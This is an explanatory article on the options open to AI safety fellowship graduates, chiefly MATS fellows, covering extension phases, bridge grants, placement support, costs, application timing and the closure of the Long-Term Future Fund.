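# After an AI safety fellowship: extension phases, bridge grants and the move into work

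## The end of the main phase and the kinds of support that follow

An AI safety fellowship is a training programme for people who want to work on the risks of advanced AI, either through research on the models themselves or through work on policy. The programme pays selected applicants to work full time on a research project for two to five months, each with an experienced researcher as a mentor. Fellows who start together form a cohort. The best-known programmes do not require earlier experience in AI safety, and some fellows have left a job or a degree to take part. They are using the fellowship to change careers, so what they do in the months afterwards matters a good deal.

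MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit that runs an AI safety fellowship in Berkeley and London. It counts 631 alumni. Its mentors come from independent research groups and from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All fellows, called "scholars" in older MATS documents, go through a main phase of 10 to 12 weeks. Some then go on to an extension phase of 6 to 12 months, for which they have to apply again.

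### What stops on the last day

According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a fellow in the cohort that starts in January 2027 receives $1,600 a week, or $19,200 over 12 weeks. The summer 2026 cohort received $15,000, also for 12 weeks (MATS, 2026). MATS also pays for travel, housing, an office, and weekday lunches and dinners. It gives technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for compute (rented processing time for training and running models) and fellows in non-technical streams up to $8,000. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan the project and solve problems with it, and offers career advice.

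When the main phase ends, a MATS fellow in Berkeley loses the income, the room, the desk and the weekly conversation with a supervisor all at once. Someone who loses an ordinary job usually still has a flat to live in while looking for the next one. Savings can cover some of the loss for a while, but probably not the compute, which for a technical fellow can cost two and a half times as much as the stipend. A fellow who carries on alone may therefore have to run smaller experiments as well as find cheaper housing.

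The research is often unfinished too, because fellows spend the early part of the twelve weeks settling in, learning how their mentor likes to work and rethinking the project they arrived with. MATS sets two milestones, traditionally a research plan about halfway through and a presentation at a closing symposium, and a fellow can meet both without having a paper to show an employer. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors from Anthropic tell applicants that their fellows frequently get funding and further mentorship after MATS to complete the project, which suggests that the main phase is often too short for the projects fellows begin in it.

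Fellows also lose daily contact with colleagues with whom they have shared an office, meals and housing. The forum essay *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes entrants who leave stable careers or move across the country, and whose friends and workmates in the San Francisco Bay Area then come largely from the same small field. Roughly half of MATS fellows are international. Those in Berkeley on a J-1, an exchange-visitor visa that depends on a sponsoring programme, also have limited time to stay in the country once the fellowship ends.

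The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a shared office and research centre that opened in September 2023 and houses small organisations, training programmes and individual researchers. LISA argued in its launch announcement that many strong people still struggled to find AI safety roles at the end of MATS because existing organisations and universities had few openings. The announcement is some years old, and LISA was justifying its own existence, so it is weak evidence about the job market in 2026. It does explain why programmes began to offer support after a fellowship.

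### Extension, grant and placement support

What they and their donors have built comes in three forms.

An extension phase lets a fellow continue the same research with less structure. MATS decides who continues based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's work, and in recent cohorts it has accepted about 80% of those who applied. It arranges funding for a stipend, housing and compute, and expects fellows to work with a good deal of autonomy. MATS now arranges this funding, whereas an older edition of its *Frequently Asked Questions* told fellows to secure their own midway through the programme if they wanted to stay on. Other fellowships have similar arrangements. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, for instance, advertises funded extensions of up to six months.

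MATS runs its extension mainly from London, where LISA has hosted it. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who head MATS, also co-founded LISA.

A bridge grant is money that a funder pays directly to an individual to do research, retrain or look for work between a fellowship and the next post. When the recipient uses it for research outside any employer, people in the field call that independent research. The funder's staff decide, and the fellow has to persuade them in writing, usually with no programme to speak for the plan. Three funders come up repeatedly:

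- Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that used to call itself Open Philanthropy, pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of career exploration. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* asks for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a rough budget, a CV and any academic transcripts. Staff aim to answer within six weeks, sometimes after an interview or advice from outside.
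- BlueDot, which also runs introductory courses on AI safety, gives between $20,000 and $200,000 for a full-time move into the field, with smaller sums under a separate scheme. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* puts the application at about 45 minutes and the decision at about two weeks. Recipients send weekly progress updates, and return what is left if they find a full-time job. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, China and India among them.
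- The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017, more than 820 of them by the count of EA Funds, the grantmaking body that housed it and that is now replacing it with a new Transformative AI Fund.

In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund says he would like to preserve its role as a well-known place where individuals can apply at any time without an introduction. This matters to a fellow whose mentor was lukewarm, because an extension depends on the mentor's good opinion, while a grant application is at least considered by someone else.

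Placement support helps fellows get hired. It includes introductions, career fairs, coaching, references, and staff who approach employers on a fellow's behalf. The programme pays for this support and its staff choose which fellows to put forward to which employers, but the employers decide whom to hire. There is often no formal application for the support, but fellows have to be ready to interview and want one of the jobs on offer.

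Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where many AI safety organisations and visitors work, has gone furthest in building this into a fellowship. Its Astra Fellowship pays $8,400 a month, and *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* promises a "talent mobilization team" to help fellows into full-time roles, and operational and financial help for those who would rather found something. Many Astra fellows are in effect on a long trial with a possible employer. In *Astra Fellowship*, Constellation says it expects many of them to join participating organisations, and quotes Michael Chen, who worked with the evaluation group METR during Astra and joined its policy team immediately after.

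These forms of support overlap. A MATS research manager who helps with a job application is giving placement support during the main phase, and a mentor who hires a fellow does the work of a placement team. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* records that the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended £563,600 for LISA's general costs, so one funder can pay for both a fellow's grant and the office where the fellow works.

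### One fellow's way out

The winter 2027 MATS cohort in Berkeley runs from January 19 to April 10, and a technical fellow will have received $19,200 by the end, on which tax may be due. The extension normally starts about two weeks after the main phase, which would put it in late April, so even a fellow who gets the extension may have a short gap to cover. The programme's list of winter dates gives December for the extension, but that fits the autumn cohort.

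The other exits have their own calendars, and several of them fit badly with a programme that ends in April.

| Exit | Who decides | Who pays | When the fellow has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension phase | The programme, with the mentor's endorsement | The programme | Around the end of the main phase |
| Bridge grant | A funder's staff | The funder | At least two to six weeks before the money runs out |
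| Job in AI safety | The employer | The employer | Whenever a suitable post opens |
| PhD | A university | The university, sometimes a grant | Usually the winter before an autumn start |
| Another fellowship | That programme | That programme | Some four and a half months ahead, on MATS's own calendar |
| Return to earlier work | A former or similar employer | The employer | Depends on what the fellow gave up |
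| Unemployment | Nobody | Savings or family | |

A fellow who wants a grant from Coefficient Giving to begin when the stipend stops on April 10 would need to apply by February 27, six weeks earlier. That is the sixth week of the programme, about when the research plan is due, so the fellow will probably have a plan but few results. Waiting until the closing symposium would make for a stronger application but leave a gap of a month or more in the fellow's income. BlueDot decides faster, which would shorten the gap, but the fellow would still have to choose between a stronger application and an uninterrupted income.

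Another fellowship is even harder to arrange in time. MATS closed applications for its June 2026 programme on January 18. On a similar calendar, a fellow who starts in Berkeley on January 19 and waits to see how the project goes before applying has already missed the deadline for a summer place. Much the same is true of a PhD that begins in the autumn. Both options suit people who planned for them before the fellowship began or who can wait.

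Unlike the other exits, the extension and the grant are temporary. After six or twelve months, the fellow faces the same options again, with more research to show. Fellows can also find a job partway through either one, so they may well go through two or three of these exits within a year. A survey of where fellows are on a single date will record only one exit for each.

### Four views, two questions

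Programmes and funders disagree about where in this process their money does the most good. Judging by its practice, MATS thinks most fellows should continue their projects, with pay and a mentor, until they have produced something an employer can assess.

Funders of individuals worry instead that capable people will give up if they can't get money quickly. EA Funds argues that applicants who cannot get funding in time may have to choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job that does less good. On this view, the field needs funding that is open to people whose plans fit no programme, including those who want to do independent research.

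Constellation's placement staff take a third approach, which is to get fellows hired as soon as possible. The rationale is that people learn more in a good team than alone on a stipend, and that another half-year of funded research needlessly delays someone an employer would already hire.

A fourth view is that jobs and supervisors are scarce, and that helping fellows can do little about it. EA Funds makes a version of this case too, arguing that the field has plenty of ways to find and develop people but too few organisations able to hire them. If that is right, longer extensions mostly add to the number of people waiting for jobs, and the money would do more good if it went to founders and to senior people who can supervise. EA Funds can consistently hold both this view and the second, because its new fund pays individuals partly in the hope that some of them will start the missing organisations.

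The views differ on whether support causes later placement. Placement means being in paid AI safety work some months after a fellowship, though programmes define it differently and some also count independent research. A high placement rate among supported fellows is weak evidence by itself that the support helped. MATS extends the fellows whom mentors endorse and reviewers rate well, and those people would probably do better than the others even if MATS extended nobody. A difference that comes from choosing stronger people is called a selection effect. Separating it from the effect of the support requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same fellow without the money or the introduction. Coefficient Giving and BlueDot both ask applicants about this before awarding a grant, but applicants have an incentive to say that the grant would change a great deal.

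They also disagree about what happens to fellows who get no support. If most find work in the field within a few months anyway, the gap is unpleasant but does little harm, and an extension or a grant mainly helps them find work sooner and worry less. If they return to their old careers for good, the field has lost people on whom it spent $19,200 each in stipends, plus a good deal more in housing, compute and mentors' time. Programmes probably know least about this group, since people who have left the field have little reason to answer an alumni survey.

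## The case for funding most fellows to continue: extension phases

MATS funds most of its fellows to continue because it thinks ten or twelve weeks is long enough to start a research project but too short to finish one. A fellow may have some early results by the closing symposium, but to turn them into a paper they have to repeat the experiments that went wrong, add the comparisons reviewers will ask for, write it up and meet a conference deadline. If funding stops at week twelve, the programme will have paid for recruitment, housing and a mentor's time but may never get a paper.

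In the MATS stream run by Anthropic researchers, mentors pitch projects at the start and fellows try some of them out for about a week, with assignments from week two, according to MATS. In the ten-week cohort that began on September 28, 2026, this leaves only eight or nine weeks for the research itself. Fellows in this stream who get funding to continue usually become first or joint first author of a paper.

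In MATS's retrospective on its spring 2024 extension, almost all the participants said they had stayed because they had only just built up momentum and were still far from publishable results. One, Sara Price, called the extension "the most valuable part of MATS" because it gave her more time to explore and to work with people from other streams. They had all chosen to stay, so their answers are not the best evidence of whether ten weeks would have been enough.

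Their mentors also wanted them to continue, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, which covers the main phase just before that extension. When asked how strongly they believed a fellow should get support to continue, mentors gave an average answer of 8.1 out of 10. They thought 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 41% could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI lab. Over 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. The extension is funded in the hope that a finished paper will remove this obstacle and make a job offer more likely. But mentors have an interest in fellows continuing, since a fellow who stays on gives them several more months of research help.

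### How a MATS extension works

MATS considers a review of the fellow's work alongside the mentor's endorsement. MATS (2026) describes this review as double-blind, meaning that the reviewers and the fellow do not know each other's identities.

Successful applicants can work from Berkeley, London or Washington, D.C., or remotely if their mentor endorses it. MATS arranges their funding, office space and support staff, but fellows are accountable for their own progress.

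Rocket and colleagues point out that fellows can be reluctant to tell their mentors when something is going wrong, because mentors' endorsements help decide who continues. Fellows can tell a research manager instead, and the manager can pass the problem on to the mentor if the fellow agrees.

Research management in its present form began in an extension phase. In autumn 2023, a MATS coordinator in London and Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who mentors for MATS, tried a compulsory weekly meeting with each of Perez's fellows. Until then, MATS had offered optional coaching, mostly on things like productivity and planning. The coordinator asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the fellow needed more compute and whether they had any feedback for Perez, and then sent Perez a summary. Perez said these summaries gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.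 MATS made this its standard form of support in the next main phase.

Extension fellows found research managers more useful than main-phase fellows did, largely because their mentors were around less. In the winter 2023–24 main phase, mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow. In the extension that followed, mentors met fellows less often, and MATS expected fellows to work more independently. This is harder for a fellow who is working on the mentor's idea and needs the mentor to choose between two directions than for one who knows what to do next, and a research manager may not be able to make that choice. When Rocket and colleagues asked how research managers could improve, 40% of the mentors who had worked with one suggested more research experience.

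### From a London scheme to most of the programme

MATS started in Berkeley and added London for the extension. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* records an October 2022 grant of $457,380 to Conjecture, a London AI company, for office space and operations. LISA later took over as host.

Visas were one reason to leave Berkeley. MATS (2024) told foreign applicants that they could stay in the United States for up to 90 days under the visa waiver scheme, or up to 180 days on a B-1 business visa. A fellow who arrived for the main phase on January 8, 2024, and stayed until the extension ended on July 25 would have needed 199 days. According to MATS, Britain allowed visitors to do independent research for up to six months, counted from their arrival there.

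London also had people to work with. MATS described LISA as part of the largest AI safety hub outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows there could stay with part of their cohort, hear weekly talks from groups such as Apollo Research, and work in the same time zone as mentors in Britain. In 2024 MATS took them to Google DeepMind's London offices, where they could pitch their projects to safety researchers. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records a grant of £1,268,000 to LISA in March 2025.

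The visa argument for London is weaker now that extensions last longer. A twelve-month extension is too long for a six-month stay in Britain. MATS also now provides J-1 visas for the United States, but offers no visa support for its London office.

The rules have changed a lot in about two years:

| Date of rules | Length | Location | Funding | Basis for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 4 months | London, Berkeley or remote | The fellow's own grant | Mentor's endorsement, research plan, outside funding |
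| September 2024 | 4 months | London by default | The fellow's own grant | Mentor's endorsement, outside funding |
| March 2025 | 6–12 months | London by default | Outside grant no longer a listed condition | Mentor's endorsement, double-blind review of the research plan |
| 2026 | 6–12 months | Berkeley, London, Washington, D.C., or remote | MATS arranges it | Mentor's endorsement, double-blind review of the main-phase milestones |

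In spring 2024, a fellow who wanted to continue generally had to win a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy while still working on the main-phase project. The Long-Term Future Fund was then accepting about one application in five. MATS saw some value in this requirement, because a funder's decision gave it an outside opinion of the research. MATS also helped fellows apply. Many reused parts of their research plans in grant applications, and one of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmakers came to explain how the fund made decisions.

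MATS (2025) replaced the outside grant with a double-blind review of the research plan. Fellows write that plan halfway through the main phase, so reviewers at first judged what fellows intended to do more than what they had found. By January 2026 the review also covered the poster that fellows present at the end. The new system puts people who write poor grant applications at less of a disadvantage, and it spares fellows a second application in the middle of their research. But MATS now both runs the extension and decides who gets it, and no separate funder has to approve each fellow.

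The MATS extension, once a small, selective London scheme, now takes most fellows. MATS reported in 2025 that 75 of the 98 fellows in its summer cohort were continuing (about 77%), compared with 36 of 63 (57%) in spring 2024.

More MATS fellows now continue into the extension, partly because MATS accepts a larger share of applicants but mainly because more fellows apply. In spring 2024, 50 of the 63 fellows (79%) applied and MATS accepted 72% of them. It now accepts about 80% of applicants, so if 75% of a cohort continues, about 94% must be applying. One likely reason more fellows apply is that they no longer have to find a grant, although the extension also lasts longer and more fellows have heard of it.

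MATS says that about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme is now extension time, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure. A hundred fellows doing 12 weeks each make 1,200 weeks of main phase. If 75 of them stay for another 26 weeks, that adds 1,950 weeks, or 62% of the total. If all 75 stay for a full year, the extension's share is 76%. For the cohort that began in January 2024, with 63 fellows in a ten-week main phase and 36 in an extension of about sixteen weeks, it was about 48%. A week of extension takes less of a mentor's attention than a week of main phase, so the extension's share of mentors' time must be lower. Someone who joins MATS today should still expect to spend most of their time there in the extension, which is less structured than the main phase.

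### The spring 2024 extension

The best evidence about what fellows do with this time comes from the 36 people who continued in April 2024, ten more than in the previous extension. About 16 of them worked from LISA, four from FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley, and 16 remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. Rocket and colleagues had counted about 20 in London that May, so a few seem to have changed their plans. Of those who signed up for a desk at LISA, 58% used it regularly, 25% less often and 17% rarely or never.

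Sixteen fellows (a 44% response rate) answered MATS's survey at the end, and 18 (50%) took part in another survey and interviews about five months later. Most of the 16 had worked at LISA, so the first survey underrepresents remote fellows, who had the least company.

About 75% of fellows finished their research and published it in some form, which could be a conference paper, a preprint, a blog post or a codebase. MATS also gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed work, but with two different denominators. In its summary, 57% of those who published got into a conference, which would be 43% of all fellows. Further down, 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. For 36 people, that is the difference between about 15 and about 21. Either number is respectable for people who had been in the field for less than a year in some cases, but both fall well short of the 77% whom mentors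 had thought capable of a first-author paper at a top conference. (Mentors were judging the whole main-phase cohort, and being capable of a paper is not the same as having time to write it.)

The retrospective has no matching figure for the 27 fellows in that cohort who did not continue. Some of them may have published from a university or a job. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how many of the papers would have appeared anyway, but later.

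Conference deadlines support the case for an extension. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, were due on May 22, about ten weeks after the main phase ended. Submissions to a workshop on how models work internally were due a week later. A fellow with early results in March had a reasonable chance of meeting either deadline if they kept working on the research full time, but a much smaller chance if they started an unrelated job in April.

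Fellows most liked having time. They had fewer events and commitments than in Berkeley and could finish their experiments. Many found research managers a great help, both with planning and as someone to talk to when the work was going badly. Everyone worked full time and nobody left early. Fellows were less sure about what they had produced. About a third felt they had fallen short of their own goals, a third felt they had met them, and a third felt they had done better.

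The freedom also left some fellows isolated. They missed the energy of the main phase, and remote fellows especially wanted regular discussions with the rest of the cohort. Past fellows advised their successors to find collaborators early, to visit London or Berkeley if they worked elsewhere, and to expect much less from their mentor. Some junior fellows had little experience with managers and were unsure how best to use a research manager. In one case, new fellows were extending the research of an earlier fellow whom they didn't know, and an introduction could have saved them several weeks.

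Career planning was the weakest part. Research managers might encourage a fellow to think about the next step, but MATS had no proper process for it. The median fellow rated their certainty about their plans at 6.5 out of 10. A few alumni had no paid position after five months, and MATS later described this as a partial failure in how it prepared people to leave.

At least 60% of fellows also worried that they lacked the technical experience employers wanted, such as three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering. Another paper can show that a fellow can do research, which may be enough for some research posts, but it doesn't provide engineering experience. A fellow who wants an engineering job might benefit more from a few months in an ordinary engineering team than from an extension.

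### What the same money would buy

MATS does not seem to have published what an extension costs, but it can be roughly estimated from grants. The Long-Term Future Fund payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues lists six grants from March and April 2024 that were explicitly for MATS extensions, ranging from $15,075 for four months to $60,000 for six. They total $180,292 for 25 months of research, or about $7,200 a month. At that rate, six months would cost about $43,000. The grants went to individuals and do not include what MATS spent on staff.

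Other figures are higher. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* lists $709,567 in October 2024 for an extension of up to ten people, or at least $71,000 each, although some of the ten were mentors. Kidd, raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That probably covers only the main phase, since the stipend and compute budget MATS advertised for summer 2026 already came to $27,000. Kidd's figure works out to $3,400 a week over 12 weeks, and 26 weeks at that rate would cost about $88,000.

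Compute could raise the cost further. The compute budget was $12,000 for the whole summer 2026 main phase, but MATS (2026) offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for winter 2027. If extension fellows got the same amount and used all of it, six months of compute alone would cost $96,000.

A six-month extension costs about as much as one or two first-time places. The 75 extensions that followed summer 2025 cost MATS roughly $3.2 million to $6.6 million, enough to fund a main phase for 80 to 160 more people.

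MATS would have no trouble finding more fellows. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 15% of 429 applicants, and Rocket and colleagues describe the people who just missed out as generally quite talented. MATS could not afford as many fellows that winter as its mentors wanted, and cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour made room for about 18 more. Cheaper or shorter extensions would also free money for more fellows.

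What MATS has written about other decisions implies an answer to this. MATS regards mentors' time as the scarcest resource. Of the mentors surveyed that winter, 95% said one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. A fellow in an extension already knows the project and meets the mentor less often, so each hour of the mentor's time produces more research.

The numbers partly support it. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to mentor and that the programme had 57 mentors for its 98 fellows, or one for every 1.7 fellows. At that ratio, 80 more fellows would need about 47 more mentors, and 160 would need about 93. MATS had at most 58 unsuccessful mentor applicants. It would have had to accept most of them to staff the smaller expansion, and it could not have staffed the larger one even with all of them.

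A second answer is that if good work mostly appears after week twelve, as this view holds, 160 more fellows without extensions would mean many more unfinished projects. This is a decent argument for giving some fellows more time, but it doesn't settle how many fellows or how long they should get. Rocket and colleagues also believe that most of MATS's impact comes from a small number of exceptionally promising people. If so, giving extensions to three-quarters of every cohort looks generous, unless nobody can tell after twelve weeks who those people are.

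There is even less evidence for a full-year extension. The 75% publication figure comes from fellows who had four months. MATS counted their publications in December, more than four months after the extension ended, so some papers may have needed longer than the extension allowed. That could justify six months. Twelve months for most fellows is harder to justify from the 2024 results, because a third had already done better than they hoped in four.

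The money could also fund graduate study. The same payout report describes a grant of $40,680 towards nine months of a master's degree at Stanford, about $4,500 a month. The fund's managers compared the student with MATS graduates near the borderline for a grant. They thought a degree offered more social support and less personal risk than independent research, but might provide less relevant mentoring than a MATS extension. For a fellow who would otherwise work alone and remotely, with a mentor who is rarely available, a degree could well be the better choice.

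MATS is trying to fund both more fellows and longer stays. It has moved from two fellowships a year to three, starting with the autumn 2026 cohort (MATS, 2026). Kidd wrote that MATS was well funded by Coefficient Giving and planned to have 120 fellows in each of the summer and winter cohorts. If three-quarters of each cohort continued for six months, about 90 people would be in an extension at any time, or about 180 if they continued for a year. The autumn cohort would add more.

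Funding most fellows to continue will make the shortage of mentors worse. A mentor who takes two fellows in each of the year's three cohorts, and keeps three-quarters of them for six months, will have two or three extension fellows at a time as well as two new fellows. With twelve-month extensions, the mentor would have four or five extension fellows. Mentors can skip a cohort, and many probably will. Kidd also wants to start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, who could supervise some of the fellows if they were willing to mentor.

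## The case for grants to individuals: bridge funding for independent research

A funder can pay a fellow directly without first finding them a mentor or a desk, so grants to individuals put less strain on supervisors. Supporters of these grants also think that programmes miss good researchers. MATS chooses its mentors, who then pick fellows for their own lines of research. Someone with a good idea that fits none of those lines has little chance of a place, and may not find an employer for it either.

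EA Funds adds that funders don't always know what to ask for. Many decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it, which works well for ideas they already know. A fund that takes applications from anyone at any time also receives proposals it would never have requested, and EA Funds expects a good share of its best grants to go to these.

The Long-Term Future Fund's support for Alexander Turner, who has studied why AI systems might seek power, is a good example. Between 2020 and 2023 the fund approved five grants for Turner or a team he led, rising from $30,000 to $220,000. Oliver Habryka, the manager who explained the grants, thought most of Turner's research directions were unpromising, but he also thought Turner did good work within them and had produced more insight than Habryka expected. He counted these grants among the fund's best of recent years. A research organisation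 hiring for its own agenda would probably not have supported Turner despite such doubts.

The fund also paid half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years while she worked on a mathematical theory of learning and alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half, so a researcher with an unusual agenda may need a grant even when an organisation pays part of their stipend.

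### What a bridge grant pays for

Most of the money goes on living costs. In 2022 and early 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave one person $12,000 to live on for two months before starting at an American think tank. It gave another $14,488 for six months of study before a post in the British civil service, and a former MATS fellow $40,000 to spend six months on research he had begun in the programme. Coefficient Giving will also consider funding professional certificates, online courses and a professor's sabbatical.

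A guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund described the usual offer to a newcomer as about six months at 70% of what the person could earn in industry. Habryka wanted the rate to be high enough that strong people wouldn't take industry jobs instead, but low enough not to attract people looking for an easy income with little supervision.

To set the amount, a manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry in the same place, and compared 70% of that with the request. If the two were close, the applicant got the amount requested. Otherwise the manager might adjust it, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. But someone who could earn $300,000 in industry would probably get less than 70% of that, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get all of it.

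An engineer who could earn $150,000 a year would get $52,500 for six months under this rule, a rate of $105,000 a year. Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By his estimate, the grant is equivalent to a salary of $75,000 to $87,500 a year, or 50% to 58% of the engineer's industry pay.

Six-month grants ranged from $6,000 for someone in Buenos Aires to almost $70,000 for someone working on AI policy. Even the larger sums would not cover six months of compute at the maximum rate that MATS offers technical fellows. Unless they can get compute elsewhere, people on bridge grants are better placed to do theory, policy research or small experiments.

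At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager took charge of each application, and the fund's chair and the head of EA Funds reviewed the grant amount. Managers wanted evidence that the applicant could do the work, which could be experience, credentials or just a remarkable application. They seldom calculated a grant's benefits explicitly, and one manager guessed they did so for 5% to 20% of grants. Another usually compared an application with a grant that was only just worth making. If that grant cost $25,000 and the new applicant wanted $75,000, the manager would ask whether the new project was better than three projects like the $25,000 one.

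Managers also relied on other people's opinions. Habryka had read relatively little of Kosoy's main work, which is technically dense, and recommended her grant largely because of good references and her contributions to online discussions. Anyone could apply without an introduction, but applicants whom the managers' acquaintances already knew probably had an advantage.

Coefficient Giving looks for applicants who have thought critically about their plans, even if those plans are unlikely to work out. It also wants its money to make a difference, so it may turn down a promising applicant who has found equivalent support elsewhere. Recipients must report any other income they receive during the grant, and Coefficient Giving may then change the grant's amount or length.

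A first grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was often a trial, and the fund could continue its support if the research went well. But renewal also depended on how much money the fund had, so a researcher who had done everything expected of them could still have found that there was no money for the next six months. The fund raised its standards at the end of 2022, when donors had less to give, and estimated that it would not have made 28% of its earlier 2022 grants under the new standards. In mid-2023 it put on hold about 40% of the applications that met the higher standard.

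### Ten weeks without income

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what stood between them and a successful career in AI safety. Almost every obstacle worried fewer fellows at the end of the programme than at the start. Funding was an exception, as more fellows named it at the end, when only publication record was a more common concern. At the start, 69% of fellows were unconfident about submitting a grant application, and by the end 82% were confident.

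MATS suggested two reasons: fewer mentors had hired their fellows straight away than in the previous summer, and people who have just received a stipend have little reason to worry about money. Fellows who wanted to stay for the extension also generally had to find their own grant. MATS has since dropped that rule, so current fellows may worry less.

For those who do need a grant, a lot depends on when they apply. Suppose a fellow leaves MATS in Berkeley on April 10, 2027, with no extension and no job, and spends $800 a week in total. The funder takes six weeks to decide, which is what Coefficient Giving aims for, and payment takes another month.

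| | Applies on April 10 | Applies on February 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | May 22 | March 24 |
| Money arrives | About June 21 | About April 23 |
| Time without income | About 10 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| Savings spent | About $8,200 | About $1,500 |

A fellow who waits until the last day to apply spends about 43% of the full pre-tax MATS stipend covering the time until the grant starts. Applying two months earlier, on February 10, would avoid most of this expense, but that is the fourth week of the programme, before the research plan is due. The application would have to rely mainly on the fellow's work before MATS and the mentor's first impressions.

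A fellow who applies early also learns of any refusal sooner. If it comes on March 24, the fellow still has 17 days of stipend, housing and easy access to a mentor in which to try something else. By May 22, the fellow has already spent about $4,800 and still has no income.

Coefficient Giving lets applicants ask for a faster decision, and some funders have been quicker than six weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, but some applicants have waited much longer. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 said they had emailed twice over four months without getting a reply, and the fund apologised. Fellows who need a quick decision would be safer applying to more than one funder.

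### What became of earlier grants

The Long-Term Future Fund gave away just under $35 million, or less than $43,000 a grant on average. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out what had happened to the projects it funded in November 2018 and April 2019. He searched briefly for each recipient on Google and on two forums used in the field, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and compared what he found with what one might have expected from the grant. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

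| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as good as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. He found that disappointing but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks. By his own count, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received about 40% of the money. Without the six grants he had little information about, the rate would be 11 out of 17, or 65%. That is probably too generous, because people who produce nothing are also hard to find online. But when Sempere followed up on some of the grants, he learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find.

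These figures are difficult to apply to bridge grants because the recipients included people such as someone who made videos about AI safety and someone who ran a community centre in Moscow. Sempere noticed, however, that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were much more likely to succeed. A fellow who wants to finish a project therefore seems more likely to succeed than one who wants to try something new.

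In 2023, someone asked the fund's managers how many of the people they had paid to retrain were doing useful work several years later. The managers had no public data, but they had made some quick internal checks and thought that these grants often got people into useful work sooner. They hoped to have outsiders evaluate the grants properly. Privacy makes this harder. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 recipients, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

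Coefficient Giving has published short accounts of four people it funded, all of whom went on to relevant work. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company, got a grant for three to six months to move into technical AI safety. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, Coefficient Giving let him drop his original plan and take it. SecureBio later hired him full time. Cai estimates that without the grant he would have made the move several months later, so a grant can help by speeding up a career change that would have happened anyway. Funders naturally choose their successes for accounts like these, which therefore can't show how often such grants work.

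MATS fellows were much more likely than other applicants to get a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Of the 42 winter 2023–24 fellows who asked it to pay for their extension, 30 (71%) were funded, at a time when the fund was accepting about one application in five. The fellows had mentors to vouch for them and workshops on how to apply, and they were probably stronger applicants on average. Even so, an open fund is supposed to help people the programmes missed, and those people seem to have had much worse odds than people the programmes had already chosen.

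### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

The fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons in the EA Funds announcement. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund started in 2017, but several funders now have large programmes, including some for career changes. Parikh also thought that people who assess grants full time lose touch with research and with running organisations, so the fund had relied on people who made grants alongside other work. Those people had come to see their other work as more valuable.

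Another reason was that some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, were legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that EA Funds belongs to. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself considering only what the charity could easily handle. He thought this was a reasonable choice for the charity but didn't want to keep working that way.

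The managers decided to give about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, which aim to improve the long-term future. They gave the other roughly $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund. That would pay for 17 six-month grants of $52,500 each. It is slightly less than the Long-Term Future Fund spent in an average month in the spring of 2023, so the new fund will have to raise much more to replace it.

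EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, and individuals can apply at any time. The fund will pay for researchers' training, but its managers are especially keen on new projects that might grow into organisations. A fellow who needs six months to finish a paper may fit less well than one who wants to test an idea for a new research group. In August EA Funds declined to promise a response time and warned that answers would be slow for the first few months. It planned to publish figures and its first grants before the end of 2026.

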